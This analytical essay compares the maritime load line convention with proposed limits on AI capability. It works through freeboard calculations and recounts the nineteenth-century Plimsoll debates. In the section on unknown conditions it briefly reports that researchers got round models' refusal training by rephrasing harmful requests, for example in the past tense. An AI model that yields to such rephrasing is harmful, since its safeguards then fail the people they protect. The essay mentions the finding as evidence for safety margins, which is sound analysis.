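# The Load Line Convention as a Precedent for Safety Margins in Limits on AI Capability

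## What is a load line, and why compare it with a limit on AI?

A load line is a mark on the side of a merchant ship, halfway along the hull, that shows how deeply the owner may load the ship. The mark must stay above the water. A treaty, the International Convention on Load Lines, sets its height for ships that trade between countries, with a margin for weather that nobody can foresee when the cargo goes aboard. Governments and companies that want to limit how capable AI systems become must likewise choose a limit before anyone knows what people will do with a system. The question is whether the rules for ships can guide limits on AI.

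A bulk carrier that loads maize in Brazil in December takes about three weeks to reach northern Europe. The master, or captain, has a usable forecast for about the first week, but only seasonal averages for the last week, when the ship will be in the North Atlantic in winter. The weight of cargo must still be right at departure, because no crew can unload several hundred tonnes of grain in a gale.

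A ship's draught is the depth of its hull below the waterline. Its freeboard is the height from the waterline to the main watertight deck, measured amidships. Extra cargo increases the draught and reduces the freeboard by the same amount. Reserve buoyancy is the watertight volume above the waterline, which keeps the ship afloat when waves or flooding add weight.

A simplified, box-shaped hull 200 metres long, 30 metres wide and 18 metres deep has a freeboard of 5 metres when it floats at a draught of 13 metres. Its reserve buoyancy is 200 × 30 × 5 = 30,000 cubic metres, enough to carry about 30,750 tonnes more before the deck goes under. A floating hull displaces its own weight of water, so sinking this one by another 10 centimetres takes about 615 tonnes of cargo, the weight of 600 cubic metres of seawater. That uses up 2% of the reserve, a difference nobody would notice in harbour.

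At an assumed freight rate of $20 a tonne, the extra layer of cargo earns the owner $12,300 on every voyage. Assume also that it adds one chance in 5,000 per voyage of losing the ship, nearly all of it on the few voyages that meet a severe storm. For a ship worth $30 million, the expected loss is $6,000 a voyage, about half the gain, and an insurer may bear most of that. This calculation leaves out the risk to the crew. If everyone aboard a ship with a crew of twenty dies when it is lost, the extra cargo causes an average of one extra death every 250 voyages. The owner would also be slow to learn of the danger from experience, since someone who overloaded a ship on 100 voyages in a row would have a 98% chance of never losing it through the extra cargo.

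### The Convention in outline

Governments adopted the Convention on 5 April 1966, and it came into force on 21 July 1968. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, administers it. According to IMO's summary of the treaty, *International Convention on Load Lines*, an earlier convention of 1930 was based on reserve buoyancy, though its drafters knew that freeboard should also keep a ship stable and protect the hull from excessive stress. The 1966 rules account for the hazards of different sea zones and seasons. Surveyors calculate each ship's freeboard from its type and dimensions. The load line is also called the Plimsoll line, after Samuel Plimsoll, who campaigned for it in Britain in the 1870s.

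The *1966 International Convention on Load Lines* (1966) bars a ship within its scope from leaving on an international voyage unless it has been surveyed, marked and issued a certificate. The load line for the season and zone must stay above water when the ship puts to sea, throughout the voyage and on arrival, apart from set allowances for fresh water and for fuel burned on the way down a river. The bulk carrier in Brazil must therefore leave light enough to meet the winter limit by the time it reaches winter waters. The treaty does not cover warships, fishing vessels, yachts not engaged in trade or new ships under 24 metres long. It sets a minimum freeboard, and the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, may require more.

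Besides having enough freeboard, a ship must meet the conditions of assignment, which are requirements for its hatches, doors, vents and structure. Reserve buoyancy is of no use if the sea can get in through a broken hatch. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Load Line Regulations and Policies* describes the whole procedure as meant to ensure that the undamaged vessel is seaworthy. It lists a limit on draught, a strong hull, rapid drainage of water from the deck and the safety of crew working there. By the Coast Guard's count, 161 countries with 98.5% of the world's tonnage had joined the Convention by May 2016.

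### The terms on the AI side

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Such models are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, discuss a medical symptom and plan a holiday. Deployment means making an AI system available for use, inside a company or to the public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading developers have internal systems more capable than those they sell, so use inside a company matters.

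The danger threshold is the level of capability at which the risk is judged unacceptable without further safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe the increasingly popular practice of defining such levels, called "capability thresholds". In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), developers promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The UK government listed 16 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

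A limit is the measured level that a ship or an AI system may not pass, and it is set short of the danger threshold. The distance between the two is the safety margin. For the bulk carrier, the danger threshold is the draught at which a bad winter passage puts the ship at unacceptable risk, and the load line sits below that level on the hull.

Writing on AI often treats the point of danger and the point at which a developer should act as the same. Bengio and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and also triggers action when a system exceeds it. If one number serves both purposes and nobody adds a margin, the developer acts only when the system reaches the point of danger. The distinction matters in practice because tests do not always show whether a model has reached that point. In 2025 several companies released models with extra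 safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Some proposals call for a limit like a load line, a ceiling on capability itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the term "Capability Boundary" for the most capability and autonomy that anyone should build or deploy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

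### Why the limit has to come first

A shipowner knows that the ship will carry cargo across water, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know even that much about how it will be used. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way someone might use the system. A model released for office work may end up answering questions from a frightened patient or running a company's servers.

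The users are also unknown, and an ability that is harmless with one user can be dangerous with another. Skill at finding software flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the thief who exploits them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concludes that a ceiling on capability alone is not enough, since it leaves everything below the ceiling open to everybody. It proposes pairing the ceiling with rules on who may have access at each level.

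An AI model can improve after it is tested, whereas a surveyed ship stays much as it was. Article 15 of the Convention prohibits changes to the structure and equipment covered by the survey unless the flag state approves them, and the flag state must cancel the certificate if alterations to the hull would call for a greater freeboard. Bengio and colleagues report that much of the recent gain in AI capability comes from post-training, which follows the first stage of text prediction, and from letting a finished model use more computing power on each answer. Other people can also train a model further or add tools and software around it. Standard tests can miss the effects of such changes. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing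 conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests remained similar to those of more reliable models.

Anyone who sets a limit before training begins knows even less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, restricts the amount of computation used in training. Its drafters would have preferred to restrict capability, but they explain in their notes that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it.

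Governments that act before they have good evidence may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Problems are also hard to fix after deployment, because by then other organisations depend on the system and a correction disrupts their work. The parties who decide also have reasons to go further than is good for everyone else, because many of the possible harms fall on third parties and a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. The owner of the bulk carrier faces similar pressure when a competitor is loading at the next berth.

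### Known variability and unknown conditions

The weather on one voyage and the future use of an AI system are both uncertain, but in different ways. The weather is a case of known variability, which means that we don't know which outcome will occur but do know how often each one occurs. A ship's master cannot say whether a particular winter passage will meet a gale, but generations of ships have recorded the weather on the same routes. If those records showed that one winter passage in fifty met waves above a certain height, a regulator could expect about twenty such encounters in a thousand passages, ask how a ship with a given freeboard would fare in them, and decide how much freeboard to require. After some years the regulator could count the losses and correct the rule. The Convention's division of the oceans into zones and seasonal periods depends on this kind of knowledge.

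Unknown conditions are those in which the possible outcomes, or their frequencies, are not known. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers found that they could get round this training by rephrasing a request, for instance by putting it in the past tense. A tester who had never thought of verb tense as a hazard could not have estimated its frequency or worked out how much margin it called for. Once someone has found the trick, testers can look for it and developers can train against it, but they still don't know how many other tricks remain.

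The division between ships and AI has exceptions on both sides. Some ships are new in ways that past voyages do not cover. Under Article 6 of the Convention, a flag state may exempt a ship with "features of a novel kind" from rules that would seriously impede research into those features, provided that the ship meets other safety requirements acceptable to the countries it will visit. Some of an AI system's behaviour, meanwhile, can be counted as storms can. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. But those counts came from use, and a limit has to be in place before use begins. Past frequencies can inform a margin only where someone has been able to record them, so the comparison between the load line and a limit on AI depends on how much of the danger can be counted.

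### What there is to compare

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extended comparison of load lines with limits on AI capability. Writers on AI have looked to other precedents. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws lessons for AI regulation from the industrial revolution. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes enforceable ceilings on how much agency developers may build into AI systems, and likens them to emission standards and thresholds for nuclear material. The draft treaty on superintelligence refers to the closest maritime precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty, which listed by name the warships to be scrapped. The comparison with load lines therefore has to combine sources on shipping with sources on AI, though neither group was written about the other's subject.

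It concerns three things: what is measured, how large the margin is and who enforces the limit.

Freeboard is a length, and although its relation to safety takes some working out, an inspector on the quay can see whether the mark is under water. AI has no agreed equivalent measure. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

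Choosing a measure of capability doesn't settle how large the safety margin should be. Even with an excellent test, a regulator might not know how far below the dangerous level to set the limit, because new users and improvements may come later. Too small a margin exposes people to harm, while too large a margin gives up useful work, just as a shipowner loses income by leaving cargo on the quay that the ship could have carried safely.

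Flag states and port states both enforce load lines. The flag state certifies the ship, often through a classification society, a private body that surveys ships and issues certificates. The port state, the country whose port a foreign ship visits, may inspect the ship and detain it. The U.S. Coast Guard, for example, can hold an overloaded foreign vessel until the excess cargo is taken ashore. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI had no established mechanism for checking, before a release, a developer's own decision that the risk was acceptable.

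## How is a ship's loading limit calculated?

Annex I of the Convention sets out how to calculate a ship's freeboard. The surveyor looks up the basic freeboard for the ship's length in a table and adjusts it for the shape of the hull. The result fixes the summer load line, and small additions or subtractions give the marks for other seasons. The calculation doesn't require knowing which cargoes the ship will carry. It relies on an assumption, stated at the start of the regulations, that whoever loads the ship will stow the cargo so as to keep the ship stable and avoid excessive stress on the hull.

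*Instructions for the Guidance of Surveyors on International Load Line* (Scott, 2023), a British government manual, lists six principles behind the Convention: enough reserve buoyancy, a strong hull, protection of the crew, stability before and after damage, watertight enclosure of everything exposed to the sea, and a limit on how wet the deck gets.

The example below uses the figures in the 1966 text of the IMO treaty to calculate the loading limit of a dry-cargo ship 150 metres long, 22 metres wide and 12 metres deep from the keel to the main deck.

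### The freeboard tables

Annex I divides ships into two types. Type A ships, mainly tankers, carry only liquids in bulk. Their decks have only small openings with watertight covers, and a full tank leaves little room for seawater to enter. All other ships are Type B, including bulk carriers and container ships, whose large hatches are harder to keep watertight. Each type has its own freeboard table, with an entry for every metre of ship length from 24 to 365 metres. The flag state decides the freeboard of longer ships.

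| Length of ship (m) | Type A freeboard (mm) | Type B freeboard (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 443 | 443 |
| 100 | 1,135 | 1,271 |
| 150 | 1,968 | 2,315 |
| 200 | 2,612 | 3,264 |
| 300 | 3,262 | 4,630 |

The two tables are identical for ships up to 61 metres long. At 300 metres, a Type B ship needs about 1.4 metres more freeboard than a tanker.

Wärtsilä's marine encyclopedia entry *Freeboard* explains that the table gives the freeboard of a standard ship of the same length, which the surveyor then corrects for the actual ship's geometry. The corrections show that the standard ship's depth is one fifteenth of its length, its hull is moderately full, its deck curves upwards at both ends, and it has no enclosed structures on deck. The example ship is Type B, so its calculation starts at a freeboard of 2,315 millimetres.

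### Corrections for the shape of the ship

The block coefficient describes how full a hull is below the waterline. It is the underwater volume divided by the volume of a box with the same length, breadth and draught, so a rectangular barge has a coefficient of 1. A fuller hull carries more weight at the same draught and needs more volume above the water to keep the same proportion in reserve. Where the coefficient exceeds 0.68, the surveyor multiplies the table figure by the coefficient plus 0.68, divided by 1.36. The example ship has a coefficient of 0.75:

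2,315 × (0.75 + 0.68) / 1.36 = 2,434 millimetres

Because 1.36 is twice 0.68, a hull 10% fuller than the standard gets only 5% more freeboard.

The next correction is for depth. A standard ship 150 metres long would be 10 metres deep, and this one is 12. For ships of 120 metres or more, each metre of extra depth adds 250 millimetres of freeboard:

2,434 + (12 − 150/15) × 250 = 2,934 millimetres

The deeper ship may therefore submerge three quarters of the extra depth but must keep the remaining quarter above the water. At this stage of the calculation, the ship may float at a draught of 9.07 metres.

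Superstructures reduce the required freeboard. A superstructure is a decked structure on top of the main deck that reaches from one side of the ship to the other, such as a raised forecastle at the bow or a poop at the stern. An enclosed superstructure adds buoyancy and shelters part of the deck. If superstructures covered the whole length of a ship this size, the surveyor would deduct 1,070 millimetres from the freeboard. For partial cover, the deduction is less than proportional. On a ship with a forecastle and no separate bridge structure amidships, the surveyor applies 15% of the full deduction if superstructures cover 30% of the length, and 46% if they cover 60%. If the example ship's forecastle and poop cover 31% of its length, the surveyor deducts 170 millimetres, which leaves a freeboard of about 2.76 metres and a draught of 9.24 metres.

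Sheer is the upward curve of the deck towards the bow and stern. The standard profile for a ship of 150 metres raises the deck by 3 metres at the bow and 1.5 metres at the stern. The example ship has this profile, so it needs no correction. If its deck were flat and its superstructures were the same, the surveyor would have to add about 450 millimetres to the freeboard.

Finally, the bow must stand high enough to rise over oncoming waves. The 1966 formula for ships under 250 metres gives a minimum height above the summer waterline, in millimetres:

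56 × 150 × (1 − 150/500) × 1.36 / (0.75 + 0.68) = 5,592

With 2.76 metres of freeboard and 3 metres of sheer, the main deck at the bow stands 5.76 metres above the water, which is enough. A forecastle of standard height adds 2.3 metres. If a ship's bow is too low, the ship must have more freeboard or a higher bow, unless the flag state gives it special consideration because of exceptional operating needs.

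Several of these corrections apply in full when a ship departs from the standard in a dangerous direction, but often give no credit when it departs in a safe one. A hull slimmer than the standard gets no reduction in freeboard, and neither does a shallow hull unless superstructures or similar structures cover most of it. A superstructure taller than the standard height gets no extra credit.

### The conditions of assignment

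The conditions of assignment cover each place where water could get into the hull, and they vary with exposure. They are strictest on the open main deck and on any deck in the forward quarter of the ship, where the heaviest seas come aboard.

A cargo hatch in one of these exposed places must have a raised rim at least 600 millimetres high, while 450 millimetres is enough on a superstructure deck further aft. The designer of a steel hatch cover for the exposed positions must assume a load of 1.75 tonnes on every square metre, about the weight of seawater 1.7 metres deep. The greatest stress under that load, multiplied by 4.25, must not exceed the breaking strength of the steel. This multiplier is an explicit safety factor, but the actual margin it provides depends on how accurate the assumed load is.

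Doors into enclosed superstructures must be of steel or something equivalent, with sills at least 380 millimetres high, and the crew must be able to open and close them from both sides. Ventilators on the exposed decks need rims 900 millimetres high. Solid walls along the edge of the deck, called bulwarks, keep people aboard but also trap water, so they must have openings that let it drain quickly. A bulwark 50 metres long needs 3.5 square metres of openings on each side of the ship, and 50% more if the deck has no sheer. Guard rails must normally be a metre high. The master of a new ship must receive enough information to load it without straining the hull.

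These conditions apply to every ship that takes the minimum freeboard. A flag state may relax them for a ship with more freeboard if it is satisfied that the ship is safe. Some current rules specify how much freeboard is needed. In the text that Scott reproduces, some ships may use a wire-rope lifeline as the crew's route to the bow or stern only if the freeboard exceeds 3 metres. Otherwise they need a passage below deck, a gangway or a railed walkway. Governments are still revising this part of the treaty, and IMO's *Draft Amendments to the Protocol of 1988* would change the regulation on protection of the crew.

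### Less freeboard for ships that survive flooding

A ship that is better able to survive damage may also be allowed less freeboard. IMO notes that the 1966 treaty provides for setting freeboard by calculating subdivision and damage stability. Subdivision means dividing the hull with watertight walls, or bulkheads, so that a hole in one place floods only part of the ship.

A Type B ship more than 100 metres long can qualify for a reduction if it stays afloat after any one compartment floods. The reduction may be up to 60% of the difference between the two tables, so shipbuilders call it a B-60. If the ship can survive the flooding of any two neighbouring compartments and meets most of the special construction rules for tankers, it becomes a B-100 and may use the whole difference. Both categories need strong steel hatch covers, good drainage and adequate protection for the crew.

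The designer shows this by calculation. The 1966 text assumes that a hole reaches inwards for a fifth of the ship's breadth, 4.4 metres on the example ship, and extends over the full depth of the hull, and that water fills 95% of the damaged compartment. The ship must then settle with its waterline below any opening through which the flooding could spread, and it must still be stable. The text suggests a maximum heel of about 15 degrees. The test leaves out the engine room of a ship this size. In 1966 the engine room counted as a floodable compartment only in ships over 225 metres long, but Scott gives the present threshold as 150 metres.

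The treaty also requires more freeboard than the Type B table gives if a ship has portable hatch covers under tarpaulins, because these are weaker. The same hull can therefore have four different limits. Each freeboard below includes the corrections for fullness, depth and superstructures.

| Category | Main requirement | Table figure (mm) | Freeboard (m) | Summer draught (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
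| B with increased freeboard | Portable hatch covers under tarpaulins | 2,543 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| B | Stronger steel hatch covers | 2,315 | 2.76 | 9.24 |
| B-60 | Survives flooding of any one compartment | 2,107 | 2.55 | 9.45 |
| B-100 | Survives flooding of any two neighbouring compartments | 1,968 | 2.40 | 9.60 |

Near these draughts, the example ship's waterline encloses about 2,830 square metres, so each extra centimetre of draught displaces 29 tonnes of seawater and allows 29 more tonnes of cargo. The ship can carry about 1,050 tonnes more as a B-100 than as an ordinary Type B, which gives owners a commercial reason to build ships with better bulkheads and to prove that they work. The smaller freeboard also makes physical sense, because good subdivision limits how much buoyancy a single hole can destroy. But it also leaves a B-100 with less protection against waves reaching its deck, which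 bulkheads cannot prevent.

### Seasonal marks and the fresh-water allowance

The load line mark on a ship's side is a ring 300 millimetres across with a horizontal line through it. The upper edge of that line is the summer load line. A short distance towards the bow, smaller lettered lines show the limits for different conditions: T for tropical, S for summer, W for winter, WNA for the winter North Atlantic, F for fresh water and TF for tropical fresh water.

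Winter freeboard is larger than summer freeboard by 1/48 of the summer draught, and tropical freeboard is smaller by the same amount. The example ship has a summer draught of 9.6 metres as a B-100, so its seasonal adjustment is 9,600 / 48 = 200 millimetres. It can therefore load to a draught of 9.8 metres in the tropics and 9.4 metres in winter. The winter margin reduces the cargo it can carry by 20 × 29 = 580 tonnes, or 2.4% of its loaded weight of roughly 24,350 tonnes.

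Ships up to 100 metres long add a further 50 millimetres of freeboard when they enter defined parts of the North Atlantic in winter. Longer ships use the ordinary winter mark there. Ships that carry timber on deck may load deeper than others, because the timber provides some buoyancy and shelter, but their winter addition is larger, at 1/36 of the draught.

The winter adjustment increases with the size of the ship, not the waves, so it can differ between two ships that may meet the same storm. A 90-metre ship with a draught of 4.8 metres adds 100 millimetres for winter, plus 50 for the North Atlantic, while the larger example ship adds 200.

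The fresh-water mark adjusts for the density of the water and is not a safety margin. Seawater is about 2.5% denser than fresh water, so a ship with the same cargo floats deeper in a river than at sea. The treaty lets the ship submerge its usual mark in fresh water by its displacement in tonnes divided by 40 times its tonnes per centimetre of immersion. The factor of 40 comes from the difference in density, since 2.5% is one fortieth. For the example ship, the allowance is 24,350 / (40 × 29) = 21 centimetres. When the ship reaches the sea, it rises by the same 21 centimetres and floats at its proper mark. In brackish water, the master uses a proportion of the allowance. This ship's allowance is almost the same as its winter margin, but it gives the ship no extra protection and does not reduce the cargo it can carry.

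### How the zones follow wind records

Annex II of the treaty divides the oceans into zones and gives general criteria for their boundaries. In a summer zone, no more than 10% of winds reach gale force (force 8 on the Beaufort scale, or at least 34 knots). In a tropical zone, no more than 1% do, and an area five degrees square may have no more than one tropical storm in ten years in any one calendar month. The Annex gives no separate criterion for winter zones, which cover waters that are too windy for part of the year to meet the summer standard.

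The drafters had to turn these frequencies into lines that a master could find on a chart. The boundaries follow parallels, meridians and straight compass courses, and the seasons change on fixed dates. One North Atlantic zone has its winter from 16 October to 15 April, and another from 1 November to 31 March. In the first, a ship may load deeper on 16 April than on 15 April, whatever the forecast. The drafters also accepted "some degree of relaxation" in certain areas for practical reasons. The zones also depend on ship size. The Baltic, the Black Sea and the Mediterranean are summer zones all year for ships over 100 metres long, but all or part of each has a winter season for smaller ships.

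Article 12 requires the mark for each zone and season to stay above water throughout the voyage, so the strictest zone on the route can determine how much the ship loads at the start. Suppose the example ship leaves Santos in Brazil for northern Europe in December. Santos lies on the boundary of the tropical zone, and a port on a boundary belongs to the zone the ship sails into. If the limit depended only on the first days of the voyage, the ship could leave at 9.8 metres.

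About two weeks later the ship enters a winter zone, where its draught must not exceed 9.4 metres. If it burns 25 tonnes of fuel a day, it will be 350 tonnes lighter by then and float 12 centimetres higher. It can therefore leave Santos with a draught of no more than 9.52 metres, with about 810 tonnes less aboard than the tropical mark would allow.

### What comes from physics and what from past practice

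Physics determines how deep a ship floats at a given weight, and also the fresh-water allowance. The flooding calculations use physics too, but the treaty's drafters chose how much damage to assume. The assumed hole extends inward at most a fifth of the ship's breadth, and a real collision can make a deeper one. The test is whether the damaged ship comes to rest in a satisfactory position, which is simpler to assess than how it would behave in a storm.

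The freeboard tables have a different origin. In 1835 Lloyd's Register, the British classification society, set a rule of three inches of freeboard for every foot of depth in the hold, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll Line*. For a hold 12 metres deep, the rule gives 3 metres, close to the 2.93 metres that the 1966 table gives the example ship after the corrections for fullness and depth. The treaty's correction for extra depth is also three inches per foot in its imperial version, although that may be a coincidence.

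In 1873 Benjamin Martell, the society's chief surveyor, prepared tables based on reserve buoyancy. According to a June 1921 trade-magazine article in the online archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, a British committee produced tables in 1885 by modifying Lloyd's 1882 tables to suit the Board of Trade, the government department concerned. For ships with a continuous open deck, the committee's figures corresponded to a percentage of reserve buoyancy that varied with the ship and was 22% for a 120-foot steamer.

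The tables were based on reserve buoyancy, but somebody still had to decide how much was enough. Marine Review (1921) describes a later revision that cut the freeboards of larger sailing ships and smoothed the curve for open-decked ships between 28 and 42 feet deep. A curve that comes straight from a formula wouldn't normally need smoothing, so the revision suggests that the figures depended on judgement about what had worked, and that officials adjusted them as ships changed.

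*Freeboard Calculation* (Kobylinski, 1995) recounts that critics at the 1966 conference wanted to base freeboard on deck wetness and the protection of the crew instead of reserve buoyancy. *Investigations on Freeboard Based upon the Long-Term Predictions of Deck Wetness* (Fukuda, Iizuka and Konuma, 1970) later examined the freeboards set there by predicting how far various hulls would move relative to the waves over long periods in the North Atlantic. The Hong Kong Marine Department lists among the treaty's amendments a new formula for bow height and reserve buoyancy based on deck wetness. The rest of the calculation still starts from the tables for Type A and Type B ships.

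Wind records helped determine where and when a ship must use its winter mark, but they don't explain why that mark is 1/48 of the draught below the summer mark. The fraction equals a quarter of an inch per foot. Marine Review (1923) described a British proposal for a winter increase in the same form, apparently of the same size, and compared it with a larger late-November figure for ships on the Great Lakes. The fraction therefore seems to predate the 1966 treaty by at least four decades, and such a simple ratio looks more like a rule of thumb than the result of a calculation about waves.

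None of these rules sets an acceptable probability of losing a ship. Josipović (2023), in *Application of the Second Generation Intact Stability Criteria in Freeboard Assessment*, describes the Convention's rules as deterministic, meaning they give a fixed answer for a given ship without calculating the chance of failure. Josipović calculated that chance for a small container ship that had lost engine power and lay side-on to the wind and waves. Raising the freeboard within realistic limits cut the probability of a stability failure by a factor of up to about 100. The result concerns one ship in one kind of emergency, but it suggests that two ships can comply with the treaty and still face very different risks.

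It is therefore hard to say how large a load line's safety margin is. *Innovative Ship and Offshore Plant Design* (Roh, 2017) describes the buoyancy above the waterline as an "additional safety margin", which on the example ship corresponds to 2.4 metres of freeboard in summer. In calm water, the ship would have to sink by that much before the sea reached the main deck amidships, but in a winter storm it would be in danger well before then. The distance between the load line and the danger threshold is some part of those 2.4 metres, but the treaty doesn't show how much.

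## How did the loading limit become law, and how is it changed?

Medieval Venice and Genoa had laws on how deeply ships could be loaded, but the modern legal limit began in Britain. Parliament argued through the 1870s about whether anyone could set a safe limit before a ship sailed. Opponents said the right depth varied with the ship, the cargo and the season, so any general rule would be wrong for many voyages. Parliament first required owners to mark a limit of their own choosing, and did not make official tables binding until 14 years later.

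| Step | Year | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Plimsoll raises overloading in Parliament | 1870 | – |
| Owners must mark a limit, which they choose themselves | 1876 | 6 |
| Official tables bind British ships | 1890 | 14 |
| Parliament extends the rules to foreign ships in British ports | 1906 | 16 |
| Governments sign the first international convention | 1930 | 24 |
| Governments adopt the present convention | 1966 | 36 |
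| Governments adopt a protocol with a faster way to amend it | 1988 | 22 |
| The protocol comes into force | 2000 | 11 |

### Plimsoll's campaign

Samuel Plimsoll was a coal merchant who entered Parliament in 1868 and looked for a cause to take up. According to Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, he found one in February 1870, when he met James Hall, a Newcastle merchant who was already speaking against overloading ships. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that Plimsoll asked the House of Commons for immediate legislation that July and predicted that it would save 500 lives a year.

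In 1873 Plimsoll took the argument to the public in *Our Seamen*. He explained why insurers covered dangerous ships, which many people assumed they would refuse to do. A large number of underwriters each took a small share of the risk on a ship, so none had enough at stake to fight a doubtful claim in court. He described a ship that left for the Baltic in November with 1,591 tons of cargo. Under Lloyd's rule for ships of its type, the main deck should have been more than two feet above the water, but it was nearly three feet below, and the ship had only a lighter upper deck to keep the sea out. It sank about eighteen miles off the English coast, and a fishing boat rescued the crew. The insurers paid, and the owner told Plimsoll that the payment proved that nothing had been wrong.

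Experts already used several loading rules that gave different limits. Liverpool's insurers allowed some iron ships to load deeper than Lloyd's rule of three inches per foot but wanted more freeboard on ships with very deep holds. Others wanted a reserve equal to three tenths of the ship's displacement. Plimsoll proposed to let each owner choose among these scales, with an appeal to the Board of Trade, so the law would stop only those who loaded deeper than every scale allowed. His proposal shows that experts can disagree about the best limit and still agree that some levels are too high.

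Plimsoll's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He reported that a trading firm in Peru had begun surveying guano ships and setting their freeboard, and that none foundered in the next four years. But the firm had also made owners repair their ships, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from lighter loading. Glover judges that Plimsoll was careless with facts and that other people did most of the technical work. Glover is descended from a brother of John Glover, a shipowner who published a hostile reply to Plimsoll's *Our Seamen*, but official investigators also found errors. Plimsoll told them there had been three official inquiries into losses in 1869, when there had been 37.

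### Why the Royal Commission rejected a legal load line

In March 1873 the government announced the Royal Commission on Unseaworthy Ships, led by the Duke of Somerset, which issued a preliminary report in September. *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission*, in Lifeboat magazine, summarizes its reasoning at length. The commissioners accepted that every ship had a depth beyond which it was unsafe in any conditions. They said that people who had not studied the subject confused this with the depth at which a ship would ordinarily be safe. A cargo that was reasonable at one time of year could be foolhardy at another.

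The witnesses also disagreed. Some thought a simple rule was feasible. One from Liverpool called a uniform load line too absurd to discuss, but suggested marking every ship at the point where a quarter of its volume would be above water. Owners would still be free to load past the mark.

The commissioners also heard warnings about a fixed line. A lighter hull can carry more cargo at the same draught, so a law that limited only draught might encourage people to build weak ships. Owners might also move their ships to foreign flags, and owners of small coastal vessels said a load line would ruin them. The commissioners concluded that they could not recommend a line based on the proportion of freeboard to depth of hold, and put off deciding whether some other measure might work.

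The commissioners' final report, in July 1874, recommended no load line. As The Spectator summarised it, they thought the government already had enough power to stop unseaworthy ships. They wanted owners to face unlimited liability for deaths and damage caused by sending such ships to sea, unless the owners could prove they had taken all reasonable care.

The objection that safety depends on use also applies to AI. For ships, this was partly an objection to having one number for every hull and voyage. Later rules addressed that part with seasonal marks and corrections for hull shape, but they still depended on someone stowing the cargo properly.

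### The shipowners' case

In June 1874, before the Royal Commission's final report appeared, Plimsoll asked the Commons to pass a bill that included a load line. According to Hansard, Lord Eslington, who had sat on the Commission, argued that the bill would move responsibility from the shipowner to the Board of Trade. He said a reckless owner could build a flimsy ship, load it to the official line and say that he had obeyed the law. He added that he had hardly ever found two authorities who agreed on where a line should go. The bill failed by three votes.

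Plimsoll and Eslington used the same figures. The Board of Trade had detained 264 ships on suspicion under an act of 1873, and of the 247 cases it had settled, it had found only 13 ships fit to sail. Plimsoll took this as proof that dangerous ships were common, while Eslington thought it proved that the existing law worked. But the Board inspected only ships that somebody had reported, so nobody could tell from the figures how many dangerous ships sailed unnoticed.

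William Rathbone, an MP from the port of Liverpool, gave a fuller version of the owners' case in February 1876, according to Hansard. He said the state could direct how an owner ran a ship or hold the owner responsible for the result, but could not do both. Plimsoll had conceded the point, saying it would be unreasonable to blame an owner who had complied with an official load line. Rathbone feared that a certificate would also make everyone else less careful, including insurers, merchants and sailors. He thought the way a crew stowed the cargo mattered more than exactly how deep the ship sat in the water, except in cases of gross overloading.

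Rathbone also worried that binding rules would hold back the owners who were improving ships. More than half of the tonnage of Liverpool's leading steamship companies was not registered with any classification society, because the owners wanted to build better ships than the societies' rules called for.

His figures on deaths were less persuasive. Over six years, 5,345 people had died in ships that disappeared, 4,223 of them in ships that a classification society had approved. Rathbone concluded that most of these ships had been sound, or else that approval was no protection. But Lloyd's Register examined only a ship's construction and equipment, as Lifeboat magazine noted, and not how the owner loaded it, so an approved ship could still have sunk from overloading.

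Foreign competition was a serious concern because no other maritime country had a compulsory load line. During the 1875 debate on a clause about grain cargoes, Eslington reported that only 14 of the 48 grain ships then in British ports of call were British. Rathbone argued that strict rules could push the most dangerous trades under foreign flags, where British law could not protect the sailors. Plimsoll responded that foreign ships using British ports should have to follow the same rules, but Parliament did not require this until 1906.

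The shipowners were right that responsibility would move to the state. Under Article 16 of the *1966 International Convention on Load Lines*, the flag state "assumes full responsibility for the certificate", even when a private society issues it. The debates of the 1870s could not settle whether this shift would make owners careless.

### A mark that the owner could choose

Early in 1875 Sir Charles Adderley, the president of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that an attempt at a compulsory load line would be "most mischievous and delusive", according to Hansard. In July the government dropped its own shipping bill for lack of time. Plimsoll shook his fist at the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, and the public took Plimsoll's side. Within a week or so the government introduced a temporary act, which became law on 13 August.

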